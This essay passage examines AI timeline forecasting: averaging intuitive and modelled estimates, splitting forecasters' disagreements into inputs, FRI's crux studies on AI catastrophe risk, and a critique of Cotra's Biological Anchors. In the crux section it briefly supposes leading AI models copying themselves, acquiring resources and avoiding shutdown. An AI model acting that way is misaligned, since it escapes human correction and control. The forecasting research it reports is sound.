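The beliefs may also be less inconsistent than they appear. The calculation assumes that the trend will continue all the way to 2,000 hours, and the forecaster never said that. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance that it will. If it doesn't, they think the milestone is equally likely to come at any time between 5 and 35 years from now. The probability that it comes within ten years is then

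0.4 + 0.6 × (10 − 5)/(35 − 5) = 0.5

The forecaster's median is exactly ten years, even though they accept all three original numbers as the best description of the current trend. They might have made up the 40% afterwards to justify the feeling, but they have now stated a belief that others can dispute.

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Daniel Kokotajlo reports that the model gave a later date for the full automation of coding than his intuition did. He thought his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. But he still gave some weight to his feeling that full automation was no more than five years away, because AI had improved so much in the previous five.

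The same group's shift of three to five years is a less pure example of learning from calculation, because the forecasters also changed some of their premises. Most of the shift came from a new treatment of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can fully automate coding. Still, they changed their minds mostly by rethinking, as in Good's dynamic probability.

### When averaging the two estimates helps

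A forecaster who can't tell which belief is wrong could average the two dates. In the example, the model's 44 months and the feeling's 120 months average to 82. If the milestone arrives after 70 months, the model was 26 months too early and the feeling was 50 months too late, but the average is off by only 12. If it arrives after 30 months, both estimates were too late, and the average does worse than the model alone. Averaging works best when the two estimates tend to miss in opposite directions.

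Suppose someone could repeat this kind of forecast many times and compare the estimates with what happened. Let the errors of the holistic estimate and the modelled estimate each have variance *s*², so that *s* is the typical size of an error. Let *r* be the correlation between them. When *r* is zero, one error reveals nothing about the other. When it is one, the errors rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the average's error is

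(*s*² + *s*² + 2*rs*²)/4 = *s*²(1 + *r*)/2

If each estimate is typically off by eight years, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between the errors | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 years |
| 0.5 | 6.9 years |
| 0.9 | 7.8 years |
| 1 | 8 years |

If the errors are independent, averaging the model's estimate with the forecaster's intuition removes almost a third of the typical error, even though the model is no more accurate than the intuition. The benefit shrinks as the correlation between the errors rises, and disappears when it reaches one. The repackaging objection therefore holds when an author tunes a model until it reproduces their intuition, because the two estimates then share the same errors and averaging them changes nothing.

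Partial tuning can improve a model. Suppose the model's errors start out independent of the intuition's, and the author adjusts the parameters until the model's date has moved halfway towards the intuitive one. The tuned date is then already the average of the two, with a typical error of 5.7 years. But if the author then averages the tuned date with the intuition, the intuition counts for three-quarters of the final forecast, and the typical error rises to 6.3 years. Partial tuning can also mislead readers, who may treat similar dates from a model and an expert's judgment as two independent sources when the author has created much of the agreement.

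Errors can be correlated even without tuning, because the same person usually supplies both the holistic estimate and the guessed inputs. Someone who is too optimistic about AI may be too optimistic in both. Measured inputs, such as a price series, should help because they don't depend on the forecaster's optimism. Recording the holistic estimate before the modelling starts should also help.

A model that is less accurate than intuition can still be useful, but the less accurate it is, the more independent its errors have to be. Suppose the intuition is typically off by 8 years and the model by 12. If their errors are independent, a simple average is typically off by 7.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 8.7 years, which is worse than using the intuition alone. The best weight for the model would then be one-seventh, which would reduce the typical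 error only to 7.9 years, too small a gain for most people to justify building a complicated model.

The formula leaves out systematic bias. If both methods give dates that are five years too late on average, averaging the two won't remove that bias, whatever the correlation. The formula also relies on a correlation that nobody has measured for AI timelines. Measuring it would take many forecasts whose outcomes are known, so comparing two forecasts of one date is not enough. Under the formula, defenders of a model need to show that its errors are reasonably independent of its author's and not too much larger.

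### Trying to make a model match an intuition

When Davidson published the takeoff speeds model, Kokotajlo encouraged readers to spend ten minutes with its interactive version. He suggested that they try to make the model match their intuitive expectations and see how hard that was. He also suggested that they set each of the five or ten most important variables to the value they thought right and see what happened.

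Trying to make a model match an intuition is a useful test because it can fail, even though it resembles the tuning that critics complain about. In the example of the inconsistent forecaster, a model with a constant doubling time matches the ten-year feeling only if the doubling time is about 11 months. A reader who trusts the measured four months can't accept that, so the attempt exposes a conflict between the intuition and the measurement. If the model also lets the pace slow down, the reader can get ten years from a slowdown of 19% per doubling. Because there is little evidence about that number, the match is easy to achieve and provides almost no support for the intuition.

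How hard it is to choose inputs that match an existing estimate depends on how firmly evidence fixes those inputs. Even when the inputs are poorly known, a reader may find that the match requires five unusual guesses at once, each of which seemed harmless alone. Changing the inputs one at a time is a better way to get a new estimate, because the reader can choose each value for its own reasons.

Kokotajlo's own attempt shows how hard a successful match is to interpret. He lowered the computation needed to train AGI from 10^36 operations to 3 × 10^29. He also suggested two optional changes, doubling the returns to software research and reducing the gap in effective compute from a factor of 10,000 to 100. The result was an explosion of AI progress in mid-2028, close to what he had expected when he wrote an earlier story about the coming years.

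He made these choices because he thought the higher returns fitted the evidence better and that a smaller training requirement probably went with a smaller gap. But he had written the earlier story with the same figure of 3 × 10^29 in mind. If that figure is wrong, the story and the adjusted model are likely to be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is weak support for 2028.

The exercise did give him predictions more specific than a date. In the adjusted model, AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026. If researchers agreed on how to measure those shares, they could check them before anyone knew whether the 2028 date was right.

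## The case that models are useful for locating disagreements

People who don't believe the date a model predicts can still use the model to find out why they disagree. Two forecasters who put their own numbers into the same equations can see which numbers account for the gap between their dates, and argue about those instead of the year. The model doesn't have to give the right date to be useful in this way. It could be useful even if every forecast so far had only restated its author's guesses, because readers can inspect the guesses in a written model one at a time.

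### Why defenders publish flawed models

Karnofsky described Cotra's Biological Anchors as "a tool for making debates about AI timelines more concrete", for people who find the kind of bound it provides helpful. It moved his own dates later by helping him see that some biological arguments for early AGI were weaker than he had thought, and he guessed that it might have moved other people's dates earlier. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), argues more generally that disagreement in complicated policy debates is much harder to discuss without a reference set of probabilities.

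Lifland called the AI 2027 model the "least bad" timelines model available. He wanted readers to see where the authors' dates came from, even if the modelling had significant flaws, and other people to criticise it and build on it. His exchange with titotal is some evidence that publishing a model helps critics find specific errors, which they could not have found in a bare statement that the date was 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that a graph they had circulated didn't represent the model's typical output, and that one of their benchmark forecasts was hard to reconcile with their own time-horizon trend. They paid titotal $500 for finding the problems. At first they said the critique would not move their median much, but Lifland later added that it plausibly would.

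The exchange also showed where Lifland and titotal disagreed. Lifland had put a 45% chance on time horizons growing superexponentially even before AI speeds up AI research, and titotal saw no good evidence for that. The updated models gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. According to Lifland, a reader who rules out this kind of growth but accepts everything else should give a significantly lower figure, though still more than 10%. Readers who share titotal's doubt can therefore tell roughly how much it should change their forecast.

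One critic replied that the quality of a forecast "isn't graded on a curve", so being the least bad doesn't make it good. That is a fair reason to distrust the date, but not an argument against publishing the reasoning. Yudkowsky, who rejected the whole method behind Biological Anchors, made the more awkward objection that a huge, careful report would give its numbers authority however many caveats it contained.

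Another defender, who works on AI governance, argued in 2025 that people can reasonably act on a flawed model, and that carrying on as before also relies on a model, though an unstated one. This defender agreed with most of titotal's technical criticism and had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying the published code. But titotal had also warned people against basing life decisions on such models and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The defender doubted that governance offers many such plans. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into state-level policy, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise, and a compromise could be a poor choice in both cases.

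This is a good argument against ignoring timelines, but a weaker one for using any particular model. It requires only a decent chance of AGI within a few decades, and a holistic estimate could support that. A model would help more if it showed the person choosing between those careers what evidence should make them switch.

### Splitting the gap between two dates

Forecasters A and B agree that the best AI has a time horizon of one hour. A expects the horizon to double every 4 months and thinks an AI can replace a programmer at 167 hours, or one working month. B expects 7-month doublings and a threshold of 2,000 hours, or one working year. The time to the milestone is

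doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

A's threshold is about 7.4 doublings away and B's about 11, so A expects to wait 29.5 months and B 76.8. To find out how much each input contributes to the 47-month gap, they can start with A's numbers and replace them with B's one at a time.

| Doubling time | Threshold of 167 hours | Threshold of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 29.5 months (A) | 43.9 months |
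| 7 months | 51.7 months | 76.8 months (B) |

If they change the doubling time first, it accounts for about 22 months of the gap and the threshold accounts for 25. If they change the threshold first, it accounts for only 14 months and the doubling time accounts for 33. The split depends on the order because B's slower pace adds three months to every doubling, and B's threshold requires more doublings than A's.

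Neither order is more correct than the other, so A and B can average the results from both. The averages attribute about 27.5 months of the gap to the doubling time and 19.7 months to the threshold, or 58% and 42%. Economists call each average a Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised the method in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. The method works for any number of inputs. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, but A and B need to run the model only 1,024 times, once for each combination of their values.

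A and B could also compare their waits as a ratio. B's wait is 2.6 times as long as A's, because B's doubling time is 1.75 times as long and B's number of doublings is 1.49 times as large. Since these factors multiply, the order in which the inputs are changed doesn't matter, and on a logarithmic scale the doubling time accounts for 59% of the gap. The two methods nearly agree here, but they may not in a more complicated model.

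Choosing which input to investigate depends on how easily each can be measured as well as on its share of the gap. Here the doubling time has the larger share and is easier to measure. New AI systems could show within a year or two whether it is closer to four months or seven. The gap would fall from 47 months to 14 if it is four, or to 25 if it is seven. The threshold is much harder to settle before an AI replaces programmers.

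Splitting a forecast into its inputs can also reveal a disagreement hidden by matching dates. Suppose C expects 4-month doublings and a 2,000-hour threshold, while D expects 6-month doublings and a 167-hour threshold. Both expect to wait about 44 months. If new measurements then convince both that doublings take 4 months, C's forecast stays the same and D's falls to 29.5 months. Their forecasts now differ by more than a year because they agree on the doubling time but still disagree about the threshold.

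A reader can make the same kind of swap in a published model, as the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn did when he put his own inputs into Biological Anchors. A reader could also swap inputs among the three sets behind the AI 2027 forecast to find out which inputs account for the sets' different medians.

### How much the best cruxes explain

A and B already know their inputs, but people in real debates may not know which questions divide them. FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's search for cruxes, questions whose answers would substantially change someone's forecast.

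The study concerned risk instead of arrival dates, but its method amounts to a very small forecasting model:

P(*U*) = P(*C*) · P(*U* | *C*) + P(not *C*) · P(*U* | not *C*)

*U* is the catastrophe and *C* is a possible crux, usually an event that might happen by 2030. Participants estimated how likely *C* was and how likely the catastrophe would be if *C* happened. The researchers calculated the remaining probability from the formula.

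Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. For eight weeks in 2023, both groups read, argued online and held video calls in which each person had to summarise an opponent's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants and the study's researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants then spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

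The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave policy responses to AI as the reason. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For example, a sceptic whom the researchers call Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, while a participant they call Yael put it at 22.9%. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% if the group reached that conclusion and fall to 19.4% if it didn't. Blake's would barely change either way, so the gap between them would grow to about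 30 percentage points or shrink to about 19.

Blake gave the METR finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a probability of about 22% and calculated that resolving the crux would reduce the gap between the two forecasters by 5.35% on average, from 22.7 points to 21.48. A plain weighted average of the gaps with and without the finding gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.5%. The figures probably differ because Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

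All of this expected narrowing comes from Blake and Yael's different views of how likely the finding is. By Yael's own numbers, Yael's average future forecast is

0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%

which is exactly the current one. That has to be so, because someone who expected the evidence to lower their forecast on average should have lowered it already. Blake thinks the finding is less likely, so by Blake's numbers Yael's forecast will fall to about 21.1% on average.

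Resolving a crux closes much of the gap between two people only if they disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters, Alice and Bob. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know whether it has happened, they will agree almost completely about the risk.

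Two people can disagree widely about an input without that disagreement explaining why their conclusions differ. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2%, and the two groups' ranges didn't overlap. But participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

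The table shows the share of the gap that answering each question would close for the median pair of opponents. A negative figure means the answer would widen the gap on average.

| Question | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030 | 5.35% |
| An AI can assemble a complicated model car by 2030 | 2.81% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 2.11% |
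| The computation needed for a leading benchmark result falls 100-fold within a month | 1.43% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average until 2030 | 0.09% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | −5.34% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates by 2030 | −10.33% |

Individual pairs vary widely around these medians. For a different pair, the METR question would close 23% of the gap. It was the best crux by 2030 for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, counting both a quick and a longer version of the question. A defender of models can fairly argue that a tool for finding disagreements should be used by the people who actually disagree, and that a median is a poor guide to any particular pair.

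The low figures also reflect a demanding test. Swapping inputs shows how far apart A and B would be if one adopted the other's number. A crux closes a gap only if its answer changes someone's forecast, and the participants had to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change forecasts about 2100. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% also can't expect to move much because, to be consistent, they can assign at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%.

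The study was more useful for ruling out explanations. Six of the proposed questions, including the one on US growth and one on whether AI would write academic papers and popular apps by itself, would not have changed the median forecast in either group. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

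The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed much more about what would happen next. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics gave a median of 2450 and the concerned group 2045. The sceptics put a 30% chance on a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, close to the concerned group's 40%, but the sceptics expected most of that risk to come after 2100. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about when the harm would come.

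Better cruxes may exist. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to name events, at least 10% likely, that would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

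Each question's score is the amount a forecaster expects to learn from its answer, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing the final outcome. The best interview question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and an ineffective response, scored 6.34%, while the best platform question scored 0.28%. For someone who puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance of an event that would raise it to 28%, a question about that event would score about 2%. These scores measure how much one person expects to learn, not how much the answer would narrow a disagreement between two people. Still, they suggest that the most popular questions may not be the most useful ones to argue over.

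Both studies rely on people predicting how they would react to future news, and people may be bad at this. In the first study, participants considered an AI causing two deadly incidents by 2030, the second larger than the first. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant said this would raise their risk estimate to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting point. Concerned participants also often expected particular policies to have little effect on their views, but several changed their forecasts during the study because of policy.

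FRI has put ten questions from *Conditional Trees* on the forecasting platform Metaculus. When the first answers arrive in 2030, researchers could start comparing predicted changes of mind with actual ones. FRI researchers have also published a journal article on the limits of such exercises, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

Scholars who have worked with their opponents on joint research report more changes in belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. One explained that the work had shown when a collaborator's intuition held and when their own did, which locates the disagreement even if neither side won. But these scholars could run new studies together, whereas people arguing about 2100 mostly have to wait to see what happens.

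### Forecasters who reject the model's structure

A and B could split their disagreement into parts because they accepted the same equation. Someone who thinks the equation is wrong may not be able to express that by changing a number in it. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, an essay on comparing forecasts, recommends putting one's own probabilities into another person's breakdown of a problem, since correcting a flawed model is easier than building a new one. But it also warns that people often disagree because they see the world differently, and so think in different basic terms.

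In FRI's first study, for example, the sceptics tended to list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiplied their probabilities. The concerned participants tended to list the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. If each list has four independent items, each with a 50% chance, the first method gives a risk of extinction of about 6% and the second gives about 94%. Two people could therefore assign 50% to every item on their lists and still reach opposite conclusions, so comparing those probabilities wouldn't show why they disagree.

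The concerned participants and the sceptics also trusted different people. For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If well-known alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's would stay the same. Timelines models have no input for whose judgment a forecaster trusts.

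One reader in the AI 2027 debate thought that AGI still required missing theoretical insights, so nobody could predict its arrival by extrapolating a trend. The reader thought the best anyone could do was assume a constant yearly chance of it arriving. If that chance is 5%, the median wait is about 13.5 years.

A's model can produce the same wait with a threshold of 167 hours and doublings every 22 months. But the reader may not believe that doublings take 22 months, and might fully accept METR's measurements. New data confirming a four-month pace would refute the 22-month figure entered in the model but not the reader's actual view. Expressing the disagreement as a parameter value would make it look as though measurements could settle it.

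The reader can spot a disagreement about the model's structure by setting each input to the value they believe, as Kokotajlo suggested for the takeoff speeds model. If they agree with A that the horizon doubles every 4 months and that the threshold is 167 hours, the model will give them A's forecast of 29.5 months. If they still don't believe that forecast, their dispute with A must be about the structure.

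A and the reader can then add the missing question to the model. Let *w* be the probability that the present trend leads to AGI without a new insight. A sets *w* at 100%. The reader sets it at 10%, and otherwise expects a 5% chance each year. The reader's median wait is then about 11.5 years, and the whole nine-year gap comes from *w*. The objection is therefore too strong if it means structural disagreements can never become parameters. But A and the reader had to work out what they disagreed about before they could add it, and there is little data for judging whether *w* is closer to 10% or 100%.

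Also, adding parameters only helps people who think the model is partly right. If Yudkowsky gave Cotra's approach no weight, the extended model would contain only his own alternative.

Some people will also refuse to put a single number on *w*. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability isn't always the best way to express it. Its example is a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6, and giving both figures is more honest than choosing a number between them.

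The reader could likewise say only that *w* lies between 0% and 40%, which gives a median wait of about 3.6 to 13.5 years. Even the shortest wait in that range is longer than A's two and a half years, so the two can be sure they disagree about *w* without the reader inventing a precise value.

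## Biological Anchors: which inputs set the date

A and B explained the gap between their forecasts by swapping inputs one at a time, and anyone can do the same with Cotra's 2020 report, Biological Anchors. It suits the exercise because researchers have since measured some of what she had to guess. According to Epoch AI's summary, the report gave a 10% chance that a developer could afford to train a transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

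### How much computation training needs

Cotra's formula multiplies the operations an AI performs per subjective second (*F*) by the horizon length (*H*) and the number of useful training signals (*K·P*^α). Cotra put the human brain at about 10^15 operations per second and set *F* ten times higher, at 10^16, mainly because she judged that the neural networks of 2020 were cruder than brains.

Cotra calculated *P*, the number of parameters (adjustable values), from *F*. A typical network performs between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time it processes an input. She expected a transformative AI to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second, based on how fast people talk, read and react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She chose about 30, which makes *P* about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain.

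One of the report's worked examples uses *K* = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With those values and a horizon of 30 subjective seconds, the requirement is

10^16 × 30 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP

Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of the time, had taken about 10^23 operations, roughly a billion times less than the estimated requirement. Because *P* rises with *F*, the requirement grows almost as the square of *F*. If the right value of *F* were ten times lower, the requirement would fall by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63.

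The horizon length was harder to estimate. Cotra noted that GPT-3 had been trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. She thought a transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as quickly as people do. That ability evolved over generations that each lasted months or years, so it might also take months or years to tell whether a change to a network had made it a better learner.

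She also gave reasons to expect shorter horizons. Human raters can approve or reject a single step without waiting for the final outcome, and an AI might build a long chain of reasoning out of short steps. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, but it beat human players in a game that typically took about twenty. Its skill at fast combat made up for its mediocre long-term strategy.

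### The six anchors and their weights

Cotra couldn't choose between these arguments, so she used three anchors for the brain-sized network, each with a different horizon. She added three more anchors based on other biological quantities and weighted all six by how plausible she found them.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
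| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, up to about 17 subjective minutes per signal | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per signal | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per signal | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
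| None of these | More than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

The figures come from Epoch AI, and other accounts differ on two points. Hobbhahn gives Cotra's weights as 20% for the short horizon and 15% for the long one. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the evolution anchor at 10^45 in his February 2026 review of the model.

Epoch AI's 10^41 fits the report's assumptions better. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. A nematode has roughly 7,000 synapses, and Cotra elsewhere treats one synapse as performing about one operation per second. Over the roughly 2 × 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, the total is about 10^41 operations. The disagreement doesn't affect the median, because the anchor lies far above it either way.

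Even the anchors that look like plain biology contain a lot of judgment. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 operations by that age. Google used more than that to train its language model PaLM in 2022. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the brain's total. Epoch AI explains that human inventions are generally less efficient than their natural counterparts, and that a low figure would have made it quite likely that a StarCraft-playing program from 2019 was already transformative. These are good reasons to raise the estimate, but they don't determine how much to raise it.

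### When a developer could afford it

The rest of the model forecasts three trends. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result about every two to three years.

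If algorithms take two and a half years per halving, these trends multiply spending by 1.41 a year, computation per dollar by 1.32 and the efficiency of algorithms by 1.32. Effective compute then grows by a factor of

1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5 per year

A simplified version of the model makes it easy to test one input at a time. Start from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020, let effective compute grow at a constant rate *g*, and ignore the ceilings. The date for a given requirement is

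2020 + (log₁₀ requirement − 23) / log₁₀ *g*

For the medium-horizon anchor, this gives 2049, close to the full model's 2052. The simplified version leaves out the rapid rise in spending that Cotra expected before 2025, which would make the date earlier, and the ceilings, which would make it later.

### What the anchors contribute

The table gives the simplified model's date for each anchor at three growth rates. The first column uses Cotra's long-run inputs. The other two use figures from Alexander's review, which says that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold.

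| Anchor | 2.5-fold a year | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2043 | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2046 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2056 | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2066 | 2052 | 2037 |

Alexander wrote that if you delete every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, "the model's estimates barely change". This is because the anchors below the medium horizon hold 30% of the weight and the medium horizon brings the total to 60%, so the median falls among the medium-horizon values. Cotra could have left out the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors and got much the same median. Karnofsky similarly wrote in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* that the neural network anchors drive most of the report's overall timeline.

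This holds only because the anchor Alexander keeps is in the middle. At Cotra's growth rate, putting all the weight on the short horizon would make the date about six years earlier, and putting it all on the long horizon would make it about six years later. Trusting only the evolution anchor would add 17 years. Whether the short horizon gets 15% or 20% of the weight matters much less, shifting the median by perhaps two years.

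The anchors also affect the chance of an early date more than they affect the median. At 2.5-fold growth, the lifetime anchor is the only one that gives a date before 2040. A reader who rejected it would have had little reason left to expect transformative AI in the early 2030s.

How much the anchors matter also depends on the growth rate. The short and long horizons give dates 13 years apart at 2.5-fold growth but only five years apart at 10.7-fold growth. So Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty would have been important if her growth forecast had been right, but it matters much less because growth was faster than she forecast.

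Alexander goes further and says that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, since AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours. But he confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's horizon length. An AI trained with feedback every few seconds can still complete long tasks, and Cotra listed this kind of generalisation among her reasons to expect short horizons. If anything, the success of systems that learned largely by predicting the next word supports the short anchor, though the evidence is mixed because developers now also train AI on longer tasks where feedback may arrive only at the end.

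### The error in algorithmic progress

If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it takes 1.8 years to increase tenfold, so a compute requirement that is ten times too high makes the forecast 1.8 years too late. An error in the growth rate changes the time needed for every tenfold increase. The medium-horizon anchor is eleven and a half tenfold increases above GPT-3. These would take about 21 years at 3.6-fold growth, but about 11 years at 10.7-fold growth, because each would take just under a year.

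The 10.7 comes from a comparison by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections of what companies plan to do next. It combines 3.6-fold growth in computation with 3.0-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. The 3.6 attributed to Cotra is more doubtful. Her long-run inputs give only 2.5, although she expected faster growth before 2025. Alexander uses 3.6 both for the growth she expected in effective compute and for the actual growth in computation alone, so he may have confused the two. If 2.5 is fairer, her error was larger than he says, since the medium-horizon wait falls from 29 years to 11.

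Alexander attributes the error mainly to algorithmic progress, which Cotra expected to be about 30% a year but was actually about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, and a little over half of the gap between 2.5 and 10.7. Most of the rest comes from growth in the computation itself. Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices were close, but her model had no input for the length of training runs, which has increased.

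Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other major component. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it was as accurate as AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

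She had other evidence of similar progress. The running time of commercial software on a standard set of optimisation problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. A 2013 review of six fields suggested that the computation needed for a fixed task halved every 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then adjusted these figures towards slower progress. She reasoned that many researchers had been working directly on those narrow, well-defined problems, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on transformative AI. Advances would have to carry over from other tasks, and researchers might have to solve several separate problems to halve the requirement. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" about the size of the adjustment and that some readers might want to adjust in the other direction.

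Those readers would have been right. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold depending on the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already made the easy improvements on a task like matching AlexNet, but had plenty left to find at the frontier. The simplified model separates the effect of the unrepresentative measurement from the effect of Cotra's adjustment:

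| Algorithmic progress | Growth per year | Date for the medium-horizon anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's adjusted estimate | 1.3-fold | 2049 |
| Hernandez and Brown's result, unadjusted | 1.7-fold | 2043 |
| Figure used in Crox's comparison | 3.0-fold | 2035 |

About six of the 14 years come from Cotra's adjustment, and the other eight come from relying on an easy task. A measured input can therefore be badly wrong for the purpose, and adjusting it with careful judgment can increase the error. Also correcting the figure for growth in computation brings the date to 2031.

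The data refute the assumed growth rate but do not yet refute the date. Alexander calls a median in the 2050s implausible because most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, but those forecasts could also be wrong. The corrected date assumes that 10.7-fold growth continues and that the requirement of 3 × 10^34 is about right. Nobody has measured that requirement, though the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, already looks doubtful. At 10.7-fold growth, effective compute reached its 10^28 in about 2025, and no transformative AI appeared.

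### Nostalgebraist's objection about Moore's Law

Long before these data were available, nostalgebraist argued that the model's complexity hid its dependence on one assumption, Moore's Law, in the loose sense that computation keeps getting cheaper at the usual pace. If that continues long enough, someone will be able to afford almost any amount of computation, even enough to rerun evolution.

nostalgebraist varied how far the price of computation would fall and recorded the model's chance of transformative AI by 2100. With no improvement in hardware, the chance was 34%. It was 52% if computation became about 860 times cheaper, and reached Cotra's 78% with a further 10,000-fold fall in price. Free computation raised it only to 88%, close to the 90% limit that Cotra set by giving a 10% weight to the possibility that all the anchors were too low.

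One defender of the model, who disclosed that he was married to Cotra, pointed out that the chance rose from 34% to 52% after a 144-fold speed-up and a further sixfold one. Some readers had counted only the sixfold speed-up, which would make the model look absurd. Since the requirement could lie almost anywhere across 20 orders of magnitude, each tenfold fall in price should add about five percentage points to the chance. In nostalgebraist's figures, each adds about six. The defender thought that a change from 34% to 78% was modest for an input that had varied by a factor of nearly ten million. He also argued that Cotra's figure wasn't arbitrary, because physics sets a maximum for the fall in prices and ordinary extrapolation sets a minimum.

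The objection is stronger for the 2100 forecast than for the median. If prices halve every two and a half years, a millionfold fall takes about 50 years, so Cotra's limit would not take full effect until about 2075. A limit of 10,000-fold, which the report treats as conservative, would take full effect in the late 2050s, still after the median. Hardware progress would have to slow much earlier than that to change the forecast for 2052 substantially.

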